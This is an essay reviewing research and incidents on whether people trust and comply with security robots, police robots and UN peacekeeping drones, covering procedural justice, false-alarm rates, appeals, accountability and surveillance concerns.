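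In their account, legitimacy comes largely from procedural justice, meaning fairness in how an authority treats people and reaches decisions. People judge this fairness by whether they get a chance to speak, whether the decision seems neutral, and whether the officer shows them respect and seems to mean well. Giving reasons helps a decision seem neutral, because someone who hears the rule can tell whether it applies to everyone. A fair guard at the office door would check every bag, say what the search is for, and let the visitor explain the odd metal object in hers before deciding anything.

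Police can show this kind of fairness even in a short encounter. *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*, by Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues, describes a randomised trial at drink-driving checkpoints in Queensland. A standard stop took about 20 seconds and was mostly instructions for the breath test. In the trial's other stops, officers also talked to drivers about matters such as the number of road deaths, and those drivers came away with a better view of the police. Few field experiments have so far tested whether fairer treatment also makes people comply, and their results are mixed.

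Legitimacy and trust overlap, since believing that an officer means well is close to what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence. A visitor may also take a polite greeting as a sign of respect in the same few seconds that she forms her first impression. So evidence that legitimacy matters doesn't rule out a role for intuitive trust.

### What a robot can supply

A robot can apply the same rule to everyone, although its software may make more mistakes about some people than others. It can give a reason if it can identify what set off the alarm. It can also let a visitor speak, but she has a real say only if her answer can change the decision.

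Respect may be the hardest part of fair treatment for a robot to provide. Bradford, Kyprianides and colleagues (2025) explain in *To whom am I speaking?* that fair treatment by the police shows people that they belong to the community the police represent. This works only if people believe the officer can recognise them as fellow members, and they may doubt that a machine can.

One study tested how people judge automated police by having 640 people in the United Kingdom read an online chat in which a woman reports a burglary or graffiti. The wording was the same for everyone, but half were told the operator was a person called Robin and half that it was a chatbot called Bobbybot. Readers judged the police fairer when told the operator was human, by about a third of a standard deviation. The gap was not significantly larger for burglary, the more serious crime.

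The researchers' exclusions may have widened the gap. Of the 320 people in the human group, they excluded the 65 who thought the woman had been talking to a machine. Nobody in the chatbot group made the opposite mistake. If those 65 had found the chat cold and mechanical, excluding them would have raised the human operator's average.

In a second experiment, with 648 people, Bradford, Kyprianides and colleagues (2024, *What do the public expect from online crime reporting?*) varied how polite and respectful the operator was. Courtesy made people more satisfied with a human operator but had little or no effect on their satisfaction with a chatbot. Inbar and Meyer's participants rated polite robots much higher than rude ones, which seems to conflict with this result. But people may notice a machine's courtesy without caring much about it, and Bradford's participants did distinguish between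 fairer and less fair chatbots. If the same is true of robot guards, a polite one could get high ratings without persuading many more people to open their bags.

People may judge machines differently when they are under police suspicion than when they want help. In *Procedural Justice Concerns and Technologically Mediated Interactions with Legal Authorities*, Saulnier and Sivasubramaniam asked 278 people about a traveller whom an airport border agent picks out for a second search. Participants thought the treatment and the outcome were fairer when the agent was a machine.

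In *Artificial fairness?*, Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021) had 642 British participants read about either a sergeant deciding whether to search some men in the street or an inspector deciding whether to send more officers to a high-crime area. The officer relied either on experience or on an algorithm. Participants trusted the sergeant's decision about equally either way, but they trusted the inspector's decision much more when it was based on experience. According to the abstract, people see algorithmic decisions as less fair, but the overall difference on the fairness scale wasn't statistically significant.

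Hobson and colleagues suggest that the British public knows about racial bias in street searches and may therefore be more open to a machine's judgement. Pitardi told SKEMA that her research on instructions found something similar, with people complying more with a robot than with a human who seemed to favour certain groups. Machines may therefore do better where people expect human prejudice, and worse where they want sympathy. This is only a plausible reading of a few studies, and participants in the policing experiments read about someone else's encounter.

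A machine may seem fairer if it gives people a hearing. In the experiments reported in Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, people thought a court with an AI judge was less fair than one with a human judge, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge gave people a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. A robot guard could do both on a small scale by showing a visitor the image it flagged as suspicious and asking her what the object in it is.

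People may resist a robot that punishes them more than one that gives them instructions. According to *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, Himavath Jois and Alan Wagner found that people were less likely to comply with punishments given by a robot and might not accept its authority to punish.

### Who would accept a robot guard, and where

Gallimore and colleagues showed 200 people a video in which a robot uses a strobe light on a confused visitor, which is a punishment of sorts. The researchers deliberately left it unclear whether the man or the robot was at fault. The robot never asks him what is wrong, so he has no chance to explain.

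Women's trust in the robot averaged 3.89 and men's 3.39, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. Women also gave it higher ratings for ability (4.73 out of 7, compared with 4.30) and benevolence (3.11, compared with 2.62), though both sexes rated its benevolence below the midpoint of the scale. Women's and men's ratings of its integrity did not differ significantly.

The researchers suggest that women may have seen the robot as an objective guard that wouldn't exploit them. They also suggest that men may have trusted it less because everyone who faced it in the video was a man, which made the danger more vivid to them. Repeating the experiment with a woman as the confused visitor would help to tell these explanations apart.

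Participants also rated how much they would like to see such a robot in eleven settings, from 1 to 5.

| Setting | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military installation | 3.46 | 3.48 | 3.41 |
| Forward operating base | 3.24 | 3.21 | 3.33 |
| Government building | 3.06 | 2.96 | 3.22 |
| Police station | 2.89 | 2.82 | 3.01 |
| Crowd control at a military event | 2.75 | 2.72 | 2.80 |
| High-crime neighbourhood | 2.74 | 2.76 | 2.70 |
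| College campus | 2.57 | 2.44 | 2.78 |
| Hospital | 2.40 | 2.26 | 2.64 |
| Crowd control at a public event | 2.36 | 2.29 | 2.46 |
| Low-crime neighbourhood | 2.19 | 2.14 | 2.26 |
| Home | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.16 |

Only the top three settings scored above the midpoint of 3. Men and women differed significantly only on hospitals and campuses, which women rated higher. People were most willing to have the robot where they already expect armed guards and identity checks, and least willing where they live. Everyone had watched the same robot behave in the same way, so this fits the idea that a robot's legitimacy depends on its setting.

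Marcu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?*, looked for the reasons behind such preferences. In 2020 they interviewed 17 Americans and showed them pictures of a K5 edited into an airport, a shopping mall, a grocery store, a playground and a residential street. None of the 17 had knowingly met a security robot, so their answers reflect what they expected from one.

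Some women said they would feel safer with a robot than with a male guard. One imagined a dark car park and said that a machine has no bad intentions. Another thought a robot would be less likely to grope her during a body search. These answers support Gallimore and colleagues' first explanation, that women may see a robot as less likely to exploit them. They also suggest that people can trust a robot because they fear what a human in its place might do.

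Other participants worried about whom the robot would protect. One accepted a robot at a playground during the day but suspected that at night it would report homeless people sleeping there. Another said that a robot in a car park would make her wonder whether something bad had happened there. Several expected software to reflect its designers' prejudices, and one gave the example of a program that treats a woman's head covering as suspicious. Some interviewees thought Black people had the most to fear from these robots, but the sample had no Black participants.

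Participants also wanted to know who controlled the robot, but they disagreed about who should. Some trusted the government more than companies because it answers to citizens. Another participant would not trust immigration officers or the local police with a robot. People with such different views of whoever controls a robot may judge the same order from it very differently, however well it introduces itself.

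### Robots on patrol

According to Marcu and colleagues, the K5 can film in every direction, detect people and unusual heat, and let staff talk to passers-by over an intercom. It is not designed to seize anyone. American businesses have used it in car parks, hospitals and hotels, with mixed results. In 2016 one collided with a toddler at a shopping centre in California, and in 2017 another fell into a fountain in Washington.

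The K5 security robot's worst publicity had more to do with its purpose than its reliability. In 2017, an animal charity in San Francisco gave up its K5 after people accused the charity of using it to drive homeless people from the pavement outside. New York's police tried a K5 in the Times Square subway station in 2023 and withdrew it within months. The robot couldn't climb stairs, and officers accompanied it on patrol.

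New York's police gave up a robot dog and cancelled their contract with its maker, Boston Dynamics, after a public backlash in which critics called it a surveillance drone on the ground. The city brought robot dogs back in 2023. Police mainly want them for dangerous places, such as a building where someone is holding hostages, and an officer usually steers them from a distance.

Chinese police have gone further in using robots in public. They have introduced a ball-shaped robot that weighs about 125 kilograms and can chase suspects at up to 35 kilometres an hour. Several Chinese cities have also put humanoid robots on patrol.

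In the best-known use of deadly force by a police robot, in Dallas in 2016, police strapped plastic explosive to a remotely operated robot, drove it to an armed suspect and killed him. The robot made no decisions itself. Marcu and colleagues cite this case in support of people's fears about hijacked robots. It shows how much harm a hijacker could do, but nobody had hijacked the Dallas robot. In 2022 San Francisco's supervisors voted to let the police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision about a week later after protests.

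Whether a robot is autonomous or remotely operated affects how fair an encounter can be. An officer who steers a robot and talks through its speaker can listen to someone, change her mind and answer for the decision, whereas an autonomous robot can do only what its designers planned for. Bystanders often can't tell which kind they are facing, and Marcu and colleagues found that this uncertainty made them uneasy. They suggest showing the public who operates a robot and what qualifications that person has, citing health care research in which people trusted a remotely operated robot more when they could see its operator.

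### Two hundred false alarms

Even an accurate robot guard will mostly stop innocent people if few visitors are armed. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people visit a building and 10 of them carry weapons. The robot detects 95% of the armed visitors and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else.

| | Armed | Unarmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot raises an alarm | 9.5 | 199.8 | 209.3 |
| Robot raises no alarm | 0.5 | 9,790.2 | 9,790.7 |
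| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

On average, the robot stops about 200 innocent people and fewer than 10 armed ones. The chance that someone it stops is armed is

9.5 / (9.5 + 199.8) = 0.045

or about 1 in 22. A maker could truthfully advertise that the robot catches 95% of weapons, and a guard who heard this might wrongly conclude that 95% of the people it stops are carrying one.

Even if the robot caught all ten armed visitors, the chance that a person it stops is armed would rise only to 4.8%. To raise it to 50%, the robot's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%. A second check could help a great deal, but only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. If the software mistakes a phone charger for a pistol, scanning it again will probably produce the same alarm, but a person who opens the bag will see that it's a charger.

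False alarms may also be more common for some groups than for others. Suppose the robot wrongly flags 4% of one group, who make up a quarter of visitors, and 1.33% of everyone else. The overall rate is still 2%, but half of the innocent people it stops belong to that group. Someone who works in the building 250 days a year would expect five false alarms a year at the average rate and ten at the group's higher rate. Someone whose medical device triggers an alarm every time would have to explain it every day she comes to work.

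A robot guard's main practical problem is therefore getting innocent people to cooperate. They are about 95% of the people it stops, and if each check takes three minutes, they lose ten hours in total. Each of them also knows that the alarm is false. A visitor who felt at ease walking up to the robot now has direct evidence that it makes mistakes, and it is treating her as a suspect.

Hobson and colleagues' results suggest that fruitless searches damage trust. In their street-search story, readers trusted the sergeant's decision less when the search found nothing, and the drop was similar whether or not the sergeant had used an algorithm. At the building in the example, about 21 of every 22 searches would find nothing. The readers were judging a search of other people, and someone who had just been searched might react more strongly.

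Refusing to cooperate is weak evidence of guilt for the same reason. Suppose half of the armed people the robot stops refuse a search, but only 5% of the innocent people do. Then about five armed people and ten innocent people would refuse, so a robot that responded to refusal with a strobe light, as in Gallimore and colleagues' video, would be using it on an innocent person about two times out of three.

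Warning visitors about false alarms might help. A sign could say that the robot asks roughly one visitor in fifty to take a second check, and that nearly all of them have nothing dangerous. A visitor who has read this could take the alarm as routine, and the people behind her in the queue would have less reason to stare.

### What an appeal would require

An innocent visitor needs a way to correct the robot's mistake, above all a person who can come quickly and has the power to overrule it. Pitardi advises companies to pair robots with humans. Bradford and colleagues also recommend that people handle serious or sensitive police matters. In the invented example, someone would have to deal with about 209 alarms, which would reduce the saving from using a robot.

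The visitor also has to know what she is appealing against. If the message is "The scanner shows a metal object in the side pocket" rather than just "Security alert", she can take out her umbrella. The robot should keep the picture that caused the alarm long enough for the reviewer to see it, and the owner should have a rule for deleting it afterwards. One of Marcu and colleagues' participants wanted people to review what the robot had detected, so that nobody would get into trouble just for being nervous around it.

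Asking for a review shouldn't count against the visitor. If the robot's owner treats such requests as suspicious, people will learn to submit quietly, and the owner may mistake this for trust. Visitors should also be able to leave without being searched where the law allows it. Those who lost time or missed an appointment need somewhere to complain later, so the robot has to show who is responsible for it.

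An owner can check whether the appeals are genuine by counting how many succeed. In the example, a careful reviewer would clear about 95% of the people the robot stops. If the reviewer cleared only 20%, the robot might be far more accurate than its makers thought, but more likely the reviewer was just agreeing with it. The owner should also compare false alarms between groups of visitors, since one person at the door can't see that pattern.

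Appeals of this kind could make people more cooperative, because they provide the voice and the reasons that Tyler and colleagues consider important. But a robot could also imitate an appeal by asking "Is there anything you'd like to tell me?" and ignoring the answer, and some visitors would probably still feel better treated. People can be wrong to see a robot as legitimate, just as they can be wrong to trust it. Counting how often visitors' explanations change the outcome would help distinguish real appeals from imitations.

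### A robot that works without cooperation

Some robots are meant to work against the person they meet. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, Christopher McClurg and Alan Wagner tested whether robots could delay a gunman until the police arrive. Their 150 participants, all men from a university, played the attacker in a simulated school for five minutes. Most of them faced robots that tried to distract them.

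Without a robot, the average number of simulated victims was 35.2. When robots moved into the attacker's path with lights, a siren and smoke, the average fell by 46.6%, to 18.8. Smoke seems to have caused most of this reduction. Robots that moved into the attacker's path without any of these distractions reduced the average only to 32.1, and adding lights and a siren had no statistically significant further effect.

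Trust and legitimacy played no part in this, because the attacker didn't have to accept the robots' authority or do anything they asked. The simulation also gave the robots advantages they wouldn't have in a real school. They always had the attacker's location, their sensors never failed, and the attacker hadn't learned from earlier experience to ignore or destroy them.

The robots would also affect everyone else in the building. McClurg and Wagner warn that such a robot could respond to a false alarm, get in the way of rescuers or mislead students into thinking they can escape. They also want to study whether the smoke slows people trying to get out.

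## Robots in peacekeeping

Few visitors to an office building dispute the owner's right to have bags searched, but United Nations peacekeepers often work where people are fighting over who has the right to give orders. The UN therefore seeks agreement from the parties to the conflict before it sends a mission.

### Consent, acceptance and compliance

The United Nations' 2008 guidelines, often called the Capstone Doctrine, set out three principles of peacekeeping. A mission needs the consent of the main parties to the conflict. It must be impartial in carrying out its mandate (the tasks the Security Council has given it), much as a good referee penalises fouls by either team. It may use force only in self-defence or in defence of that mandate.

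The UN Security Council has authorised some peacekeeping missions to use "all necessary means" to protect civilians under imminent threat. The UN training text *Principles of UN Peacekeeping* (2024) explains that newer mandates often leave out the word "imminent", so peacekeepers may act against attackers before they strike. An armed robot working under such a mandate might have to judge who is about to attack, which is much harder than detecting that somebody is shooting.

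Governments and armed groups consent to peacekeeping missions, and they can withdraw that consent. The Security Council ended its mission in Mali in June 2023 because the country's transitional government had withdrawn consent. A party can also withdraw consent without announcing it. Eritrea restricted the movements of a mission on its border with Ethiopia and cut off the mission's fuel, and the Council ended that mission in 2008.

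According to the UN's guidelines, the people who live near a mission may not want it there, even when the main parties consent. The guidelines link a mission's legitimacy among local people to how fairly it acts, how sparingly it uses force and how decently it treats people. This is close to the idea of procedural justice in policing. However, a community's acceptance of a mission is different from an individual's compliance with a peacekeeper's order.

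Suppose a government has agreed to a UN checkpoint where an armed robot searches vehicles. People in the nearest village resent the mission because its trucks have ruined a field. A farmer there dislikes the robot as much as anyone, but opens his van because he has to get to market. The mission has the government's consent and the farmer's compliance, but not the village's acceptance. In another village, people might welcome the mission while one trader refuses a search because she is carrying her savings.

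Intuitive trust could affect whether the farmer complies. Over many such encounters, it might also affect what his village thinks of the mission. It can do little to win the government's consent, which the mission needs before anyone meets its robots.

### An armed robot in a virtual market

James Bliss, a psychologist at Old Dominion University in Virginia, led three years of experiments on whether people comply with armed robots. The US Air Force supported the work with nearly $800,000 (Cawley, 2018, *ODU Researcher Explores our Trust of Robots*). *Robot Peacekeepers* (Bliss, Gao and colleagues, 2019) summarises the results. Joachim Meyer, of Inbar and Meyer, collected the Israeli data in the first year.

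Participants first answered questions about weapons, their general readiness to trust, and their trust in robots. They then entered a virtual marketplace and bought an item from each of 18 vendors in a set order. As they shopped, robots carrying non-lethal weapons approached them and demanded personal items. After deciding whether to hand over an item, participants filled in a short questionnaire about how much they trusted that robot. The researchers also recorded how long participants took to decide and how accurately they shopped.

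Each participant met several robots, which differed in ways that changed from year to year.

| Year | Participants | How the robots differed | What made people decide more slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 153, from the United States, China, Japan and Israel | Wording that stressed emotion, behaviour or cognition, in an analytic or comparative style | Analytic or emotional wording |
| 2 | 140, from the United States, China and Japan | Offensive or defensive patrol orders, with or without a lethal backup weapon | Offensive orders, lethal backup |
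| 3 | 140, from the United States, China and Japan | Human-like, robotic or mixed appearance, with a taser or pepper spray | Robotic appearance, pepper spray |

People did not always trust a robot less when they took longer to decide about it. They decided more slowly about robotic-looking robots and trusted them less than human-like ones, as expected if distrust caused the hesitation. But they also took longer when a robot worded its demand in analytic or emotional terms or had pepper spray, and they trusted these robots more.

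An analytic demand may take longer to think through, and someone who thinks it through may end up trusting the robot deliberately, for a reason. It is harder to explain why pepper spray should both slow people down and increase their trust. Decision time is also a poor substitute for asking people whether they trust a robot.

The evidence that trust and compliance are related is stronger. Bliss and colleagues report that their behavioural and questionnaire measures of trust correlated in all three years, which supports Inbar and Meyer's claim that people cooperate more with robots they trust. However, participants rated each robot after deciding whether to obey it, a weakness shared by the Harvard dormitory study.

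In the first two years, but not the third, compliance was also related to people's general readiness to trust. The researchers measured that readiness before anyone met a robot, so the decision to comply can't have influenced it. However, designers can't change this readiness by giving the robot a friendlier face.

Fear could explain some of the compliance too. Every robot in the market carried a weapon, so the experiments can't show how many people would have handed over their belongings to an unarmed one. Bliss and colleagues conclude that a robot's wording, duties and human-likeness may be useful for getting people to comply. But people who obey because they fear a weapon are also complying, and a mission that relied on that fear would probably lose the village's acceptance.

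### Nationality and residence

American and Chinese participants generally complied most often, but Americans tended to trust the robots more than other groups did, whichever country they lived in. This suggests that something other than trust contributed to Chinese participants' compliance, perhaps respect for authority or a wish to continue shopping. The experiments weren't designed to separate such motives.

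In May 2018, while still at an early stage of the analysis, Bliss told Cawley that Japanese participants seemed more likely to comply, and explained this by Japan's advanced use of robots. The final summary names Americans and Chinese instead. His explanation had sounded plausible because many people expect the Japanese to be at ease with robots. Zeng and colleagues also found little support for that idea, since their German participants were significantly more accepting of a public cleaning robot than their Japanese ones. Acceptance was directly linked to interest and anger in Germany, and to surprise and fear in Japan.

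Nationality may affect trust in peacekeeping robots less than it seems to. *Trust of Simulated Robotic Peacekeepers among Resident and Expatriate Americans* (Long, Karpinsky and Bliss, 2017) compared Americans living in Japan, the United States and China. Those in Japan trusted the robots most and those in China least. The researchers suggest that people who choose to live abroad may have a particular attitude to trust. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the two expatriate groups differed from Americans at home in opposite directions. Perhaps different kinds of people move to Japan and China, or living there changes them.

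Cawley describes seven cultural groups of 20 people each, which is too few to settle whether the groups differ. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. Smaller cultural differences could easily have gone unnoticed.

The researchers also recruited partly through acquaintances, starting from college classes, language schools and government laboratories. They collected some of the data in cafés and churches when other rooms became unavailable. Friends often share attitudes, so 20 Americans in Beijing who know one another may tell us less about Americans in China than 20 strangers would.

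Participants in the experiments risked losing only virtual possessions, and they received about $10 for taking part. Their comments suggested they took the task seriously. Bliss and colleagues have since begun a version with a virtual-reality headset that tracks where people look.

The participants also came from countries at peace or, in Israel's case, from a country with a strong state and army. None came from a place where UN peacekeepers patrol among civilians after a civil war. People who have had to pay armed men at roadblocks might hand over their belongings to a robot faster than anyone in the study, but trust it less. They might also prefer a robot to those men.

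### What UN missions have done

UN missions have mostly used unmanned machines to watch people rather than to give them orders. According to Dorn and Webb's *Eyes in the Sky for Peacekeeping* (2017), the UN first used drones under its direct control in the Democratic Republic of Congo in December 2013. A contractor flew five unarmed drones for €10 million a year. Member states had already flown their own drones alongside UN missions. One of these lost contact with its base in Chad in 2009 and started to return, but nobody had entered the base's location, so it flew north towards Europe until it crashed.

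*In the Eye of the Beholder?* (Karlsrud and Rosén, 2013) predicted that surveillance drones would give missions better information and help them make decisions. Drones with infrared cameras soon let the Congo mission keep watch at night, when much of the smuggling and many atrocities took place. In May 2014, a drone on a training flight spotted a boat sinking on Lake Kivu, and peacekeepers rescued 14 people.

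But better pictures didn't always lead to more protection. Five drones could watch only a small part of a country almost the size of Western Europe. About six people worked in the mission's drone unit and 15 in its analysis centre, whereas a comparable American operation would have had several hundred.

Missions in other countries later used drones too. Dutch, Swedish and German contingents flew them in Mali. In the Central African Republic, the UN used one tethered to a truck during Pope Francis's visit in 2015.

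The clearest account of how local people saw the drones concerns a crash in October 2014, when one of the five came down on farmland north of Goma, in eastern Congo. O'Grady (2015), in *How a U.N. Drone Crashed in Congo and Was Promptly Forgotten*, found that the engine and tail had stayed in a resident's home for months, while other wreckage lay in a field whose owner could no longer afford to farm. Dorn and Webb write that UN officials had promised to pay for the lost crops, but the money didn't come. Faustin Zabayo, who ran the local youth council, thought officials were staying away because "they know if they come, we will ask them to pay".

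One journalist's interviews near a crash site suggest why a useful machine can get a bad reputation, though they don't show what most Congolese people thought of the drones. Everyone nearby could see the wreck, but villagers may never learn that a drone helped to prevent an attack, and the people pulled from Lake Kivu may not have known that a drone had found them.

These residents judged the UN by what it did in the months after the accident, not by a first impression of the drone. Intuitive trust therefore explains little of their resentment, and a friendlier-looking drone would hardly have reduced it.

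Peacekeepers have used remotely operated machines to clear mines and deal with bombs. These machines keep people away from explosives, and civilians seldom interact with them. No UN mission is known to have put a robot in charge of searching or directing people. UN policy has encouraged new technology. In 2014 an expert panel recommended more drones, including small ones for troops in the field, and a strategy for the digital transformation of peacekeeping followed in 2021. The strategy also commits missions to using technology responsibly.

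The UN's need for unmanned machines may be growing. In December 2025 the Security Council extended the Congo mission until 20 December 2026 and left open the possibility of sending peacekeepers to monitor a ceasefire in South Kivu (Mishra, 2025). Two months later Jean-Pierre Lacroix, the head of UN peacekeeping, said he would not send helicopters carrying staff into areas where jamming or nearby drones put them at risk (Africanews, *United Nations wants 'security guarantees' to monitor DR Congo ceasefire*, 2026).

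### Surrendering to a machine

Soldiers have gone further than bystanders in cooperating with machines, even surrendering to one. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers on Failaka Island waved white cloth at a small American drone. They had learned that shells from a battleship were likely to follow when it appeared.

In May 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut, Ukraine, gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. The operators dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked behind it to Ukrainian lines. In July 2025, a Ukrainian brigade announced that it had taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots. By its account, one robot had blown up at the entrance to a Russian position, and the soldiers inside surrendered when they saw another coming.

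These soldiers cooperated and made themselves extremely vulnerable, both of which would normally count as evidence of trust. A soldier who leaves cover with his hands up must think there is some chance that whoever controls the machine will spare him, since otherwise he would gain nothing by surrendering.

But he may need very little trust to surrender. Suppose he thinks he has a 20% chance of surviving if he stays where he is, and a 50% chance that the drone's operators would accept his surrender rather than kill him. He should then surrender, even though he has little trust in the operators. As in the fire scenario that Weerawardhana and colleagues devised, a frightened person with no good alternative can follow a machine he hardly trusts.

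Any trust here is probably trust in people. The soldier near Bakhmut was appealing to the operators who could see him through the camera, and the soldiers on Failaka recognised the drone as part of a ship's gunnery. Its shape and sound mattered because they knew gunfire would follow. Their reaction was quite different from that of a visitor who feels at ease because a robot has a calm voice.

These cases do not show that people readily surrender to machines, because armies have good reason to publish films of enemies giving up. The films seldom include soldiers who tried to surrender to a drone and died, and nobody knows how many others hid, ran or shot at the machine instead.

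Surrender to a drone is also a poor model for peacekeeping, because the drone belongs to one side of a war, while the UN is supposed to be impartial and to have the parties' consent. Yet the farmer at the checkpoint might see little difference if the robot there is armed. Unlike a surrendering soldier, he can turn back, but only if he is sure that the robot won't treat that as a threat. A mission that wants willing cooperation would have to make clear that drivers can turn back safely, for example by marking a place to turn round before the checkpoint.

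### Fewer casualties and more restraint

Robots could keep peacekeepers out of danger. More than 4,000 have died on duty since the UN's first missions in 1948. A mission that won't risk a helicopter crew might still send a drone to check whether a ceasefire is holding, because nobody would be on board if jamming brought it down.

PAX (2025), a Dutch peace organisation, writes that fighting from a distance reduces the risk to soldiers but not always to civilians on the ground. Unarmed drones can also hurt people. In 2006 a Belgian surveillance drone supporting a European force crashed near Kinshasa's airport, killing one person and injuring two. Dorn and Webb note that drones are more likely to crash than aircraft with a pilot on board.

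A robot could also show more restraint than a soldier. Suppose a car speeds towards a checkpoint. A soldier has a few seconds to decide whether the driver is attacking or has lost his brakes, and he may shoot because he is afraid of dying. A robot could let the car hit it. That would suit the UN's rule that missions should use as little force as possible.

Still, this restraint depends on what the robot's owners want. They might program an expensive machine to protect itself, and UN doctrine would let an armed robot use force to defend the civilians behind it or the mandate. The robot would then face much the same question about the driver as the soldier did. It would have no fear to distort its judgement, but it may be worse than the soldier at recognising that a woman in the passenger seat is waving for help.

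People may also take advantage of a robot that never fights back. In economic games, players exploited cooperative machines more readily than cooperative people. The UN expects those who feel threatened by a mission to test it for weakness, especially in its early stages. An unarmed robot at a roadblock would be easy to push aside. Human peacekeepers nearby could discourage this, but this would put them back in danger.

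Robots have a clearer advantage in avoiding sexual exploitation and abuse. Such misconduct by peacekeepers has badly damaged the UN's reputation, and the organisation requires its staff to be trained on the subject. A robot that searches people can't demand sex for letting them through. Its operator could misuse the pictures it takes, however, so the mission would still have to supervise operators.

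### Risk, responsibility and data

Soldiers who patrol a dangerous road show residents that the mission thinks they are worth protecting. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, this is evidence of benevolence, and it is more convincing than a friendly greeting because the soldiers are risking their lives. Sending a robot instead gives no such evidence. Residents might even conclude that the countries supplying the mission care more about their own soldiers than about them.

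But soldiers who seldom leave their base don't share much of the risk either, and patrols never reach many places. M'Hand Ladjouzi, who headed the Congo mission's office in Bunia, said that one Bangladeshi battalion had to cover an area larger than Bangladesh. In such an area, the only alternative to a robot may be nobody. A robot would be worth having if it brought help, but if it only filmed an attack while no one came, residents could reasonably be angrier than if the mission had never seen the attack.

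Governments may also use force more readily when their own soldiers are safe. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) notes that existing research suggests unmanned systems somewhat influence leaders' readiness to use lethal force, though the size of the effect remains unclear. In peacekeeping, a government might approve a reckless operation because none of its soldiers would die, or it might agree to protect a town it would otherwise have left undefended.

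When a robot harms someone, it may be hard to find anyone who will take responsibility. If a checkpoint robot wounds a farmer, the UN could blame the country that supplied it, the country could blame the contractor who operated it, and the contractor could blame the maker. Asaro (2016), in *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, points out that neither humans nor robots may usually use violence against people, but the state authorises police officers to do so in certain circumstances. It isn't clear that a mission could pass its own authority to use force on to a machine, particularly if no officer made the decision to use it.

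One reply is that a checkpoint robot could record what it saw, what it said and who gave it instructions, and this might be better evidence than the memories of frightened soldiers. But knowing who is responsible isn't enough to get people paid. Residents near Goma knew whose drone had crashed, because its tail carried UN insignia, and they still didn't get their money. A mission that uses robots among civilians would need a local office where people could make claims, and a budget for paying those claims.

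The records themselves can cause distrust. When the UN proposed flying drones in Congo, a Rwandan diplomat, Olivier Nduhungirehe, objected that Africa must not become a laboratory for foreign intelligence devices, though Rwanda's president later supported the drones. Some countries that supplied peacekeepers worried that the cameras would film their troops. The Igarapé Institute (2017), a Brazilian research organisation, describes uncertainty about how the mission secured and used its data, and Dorn and Webb wrote that nobody had settled how long the mission could keep it.

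Aid groups objected to drones that collected both military and humanitarian information. They worried that people might stop seeing aid workers as neutral if the same aircraft were used to look for both displaced families and rebels. This worry was more pressing for the Congo mission because the Security Council had told it to fight armed groups and support the government. If the mission gave the army pictures of a village, the villagers would have good reason to see its drones as the government's.

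Surveillance can also help a mission be impartial. In 2006, the Belgian drones in Congo revealed that the government was importing tanks by rail in violation of Security Council resolutions. A mission that reports violations by every side gives people some evidence that it isn't working for any one side. But people would have to hear about those reports, and the government might withdraw its consent to the mission because of them.

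### Fear of drones

UN officials in Congo called their aircraft "unarmed unmanned aerial vehicles" because people associated the word "drone" with American air strikes. The name may have reassured diplomats, but people on the ground could only hear the aircraft and perhaps see a small shape in the sky. Martin Kobler, who led the mission, said that the aircraft also had "a psychological effect", according to DroneLife (2014). He presumably meant on armed groups, but civilians under the flight path could hear the aircraft too.

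Fear of one drone can spread to others that look or sound like it. The UN delayed sending drones to Mali partly because people might confuse them with those France and the United States were flying there against terrorists. The problem is now worse in eastern Congo, where, according to Arab News' *Civilians caught in war of drones in eastern DR Congo* (2026), drones have been hitting civilians far from the front line.

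A mission could tell villages about its flights in advance, paint its aircraft a distinctive colour and ask local leaders what would reassure people. However, armed groups would also learn the announced flight times, and nobody can see the colour at night. Ground robots would be easier to trust, because people can see them up close, hear them explain themselves politely and watch how they treat others in the queue. A farmer who hears a drone over his field can do none of these things, and he would be wise to take cover until he knows whose it is.
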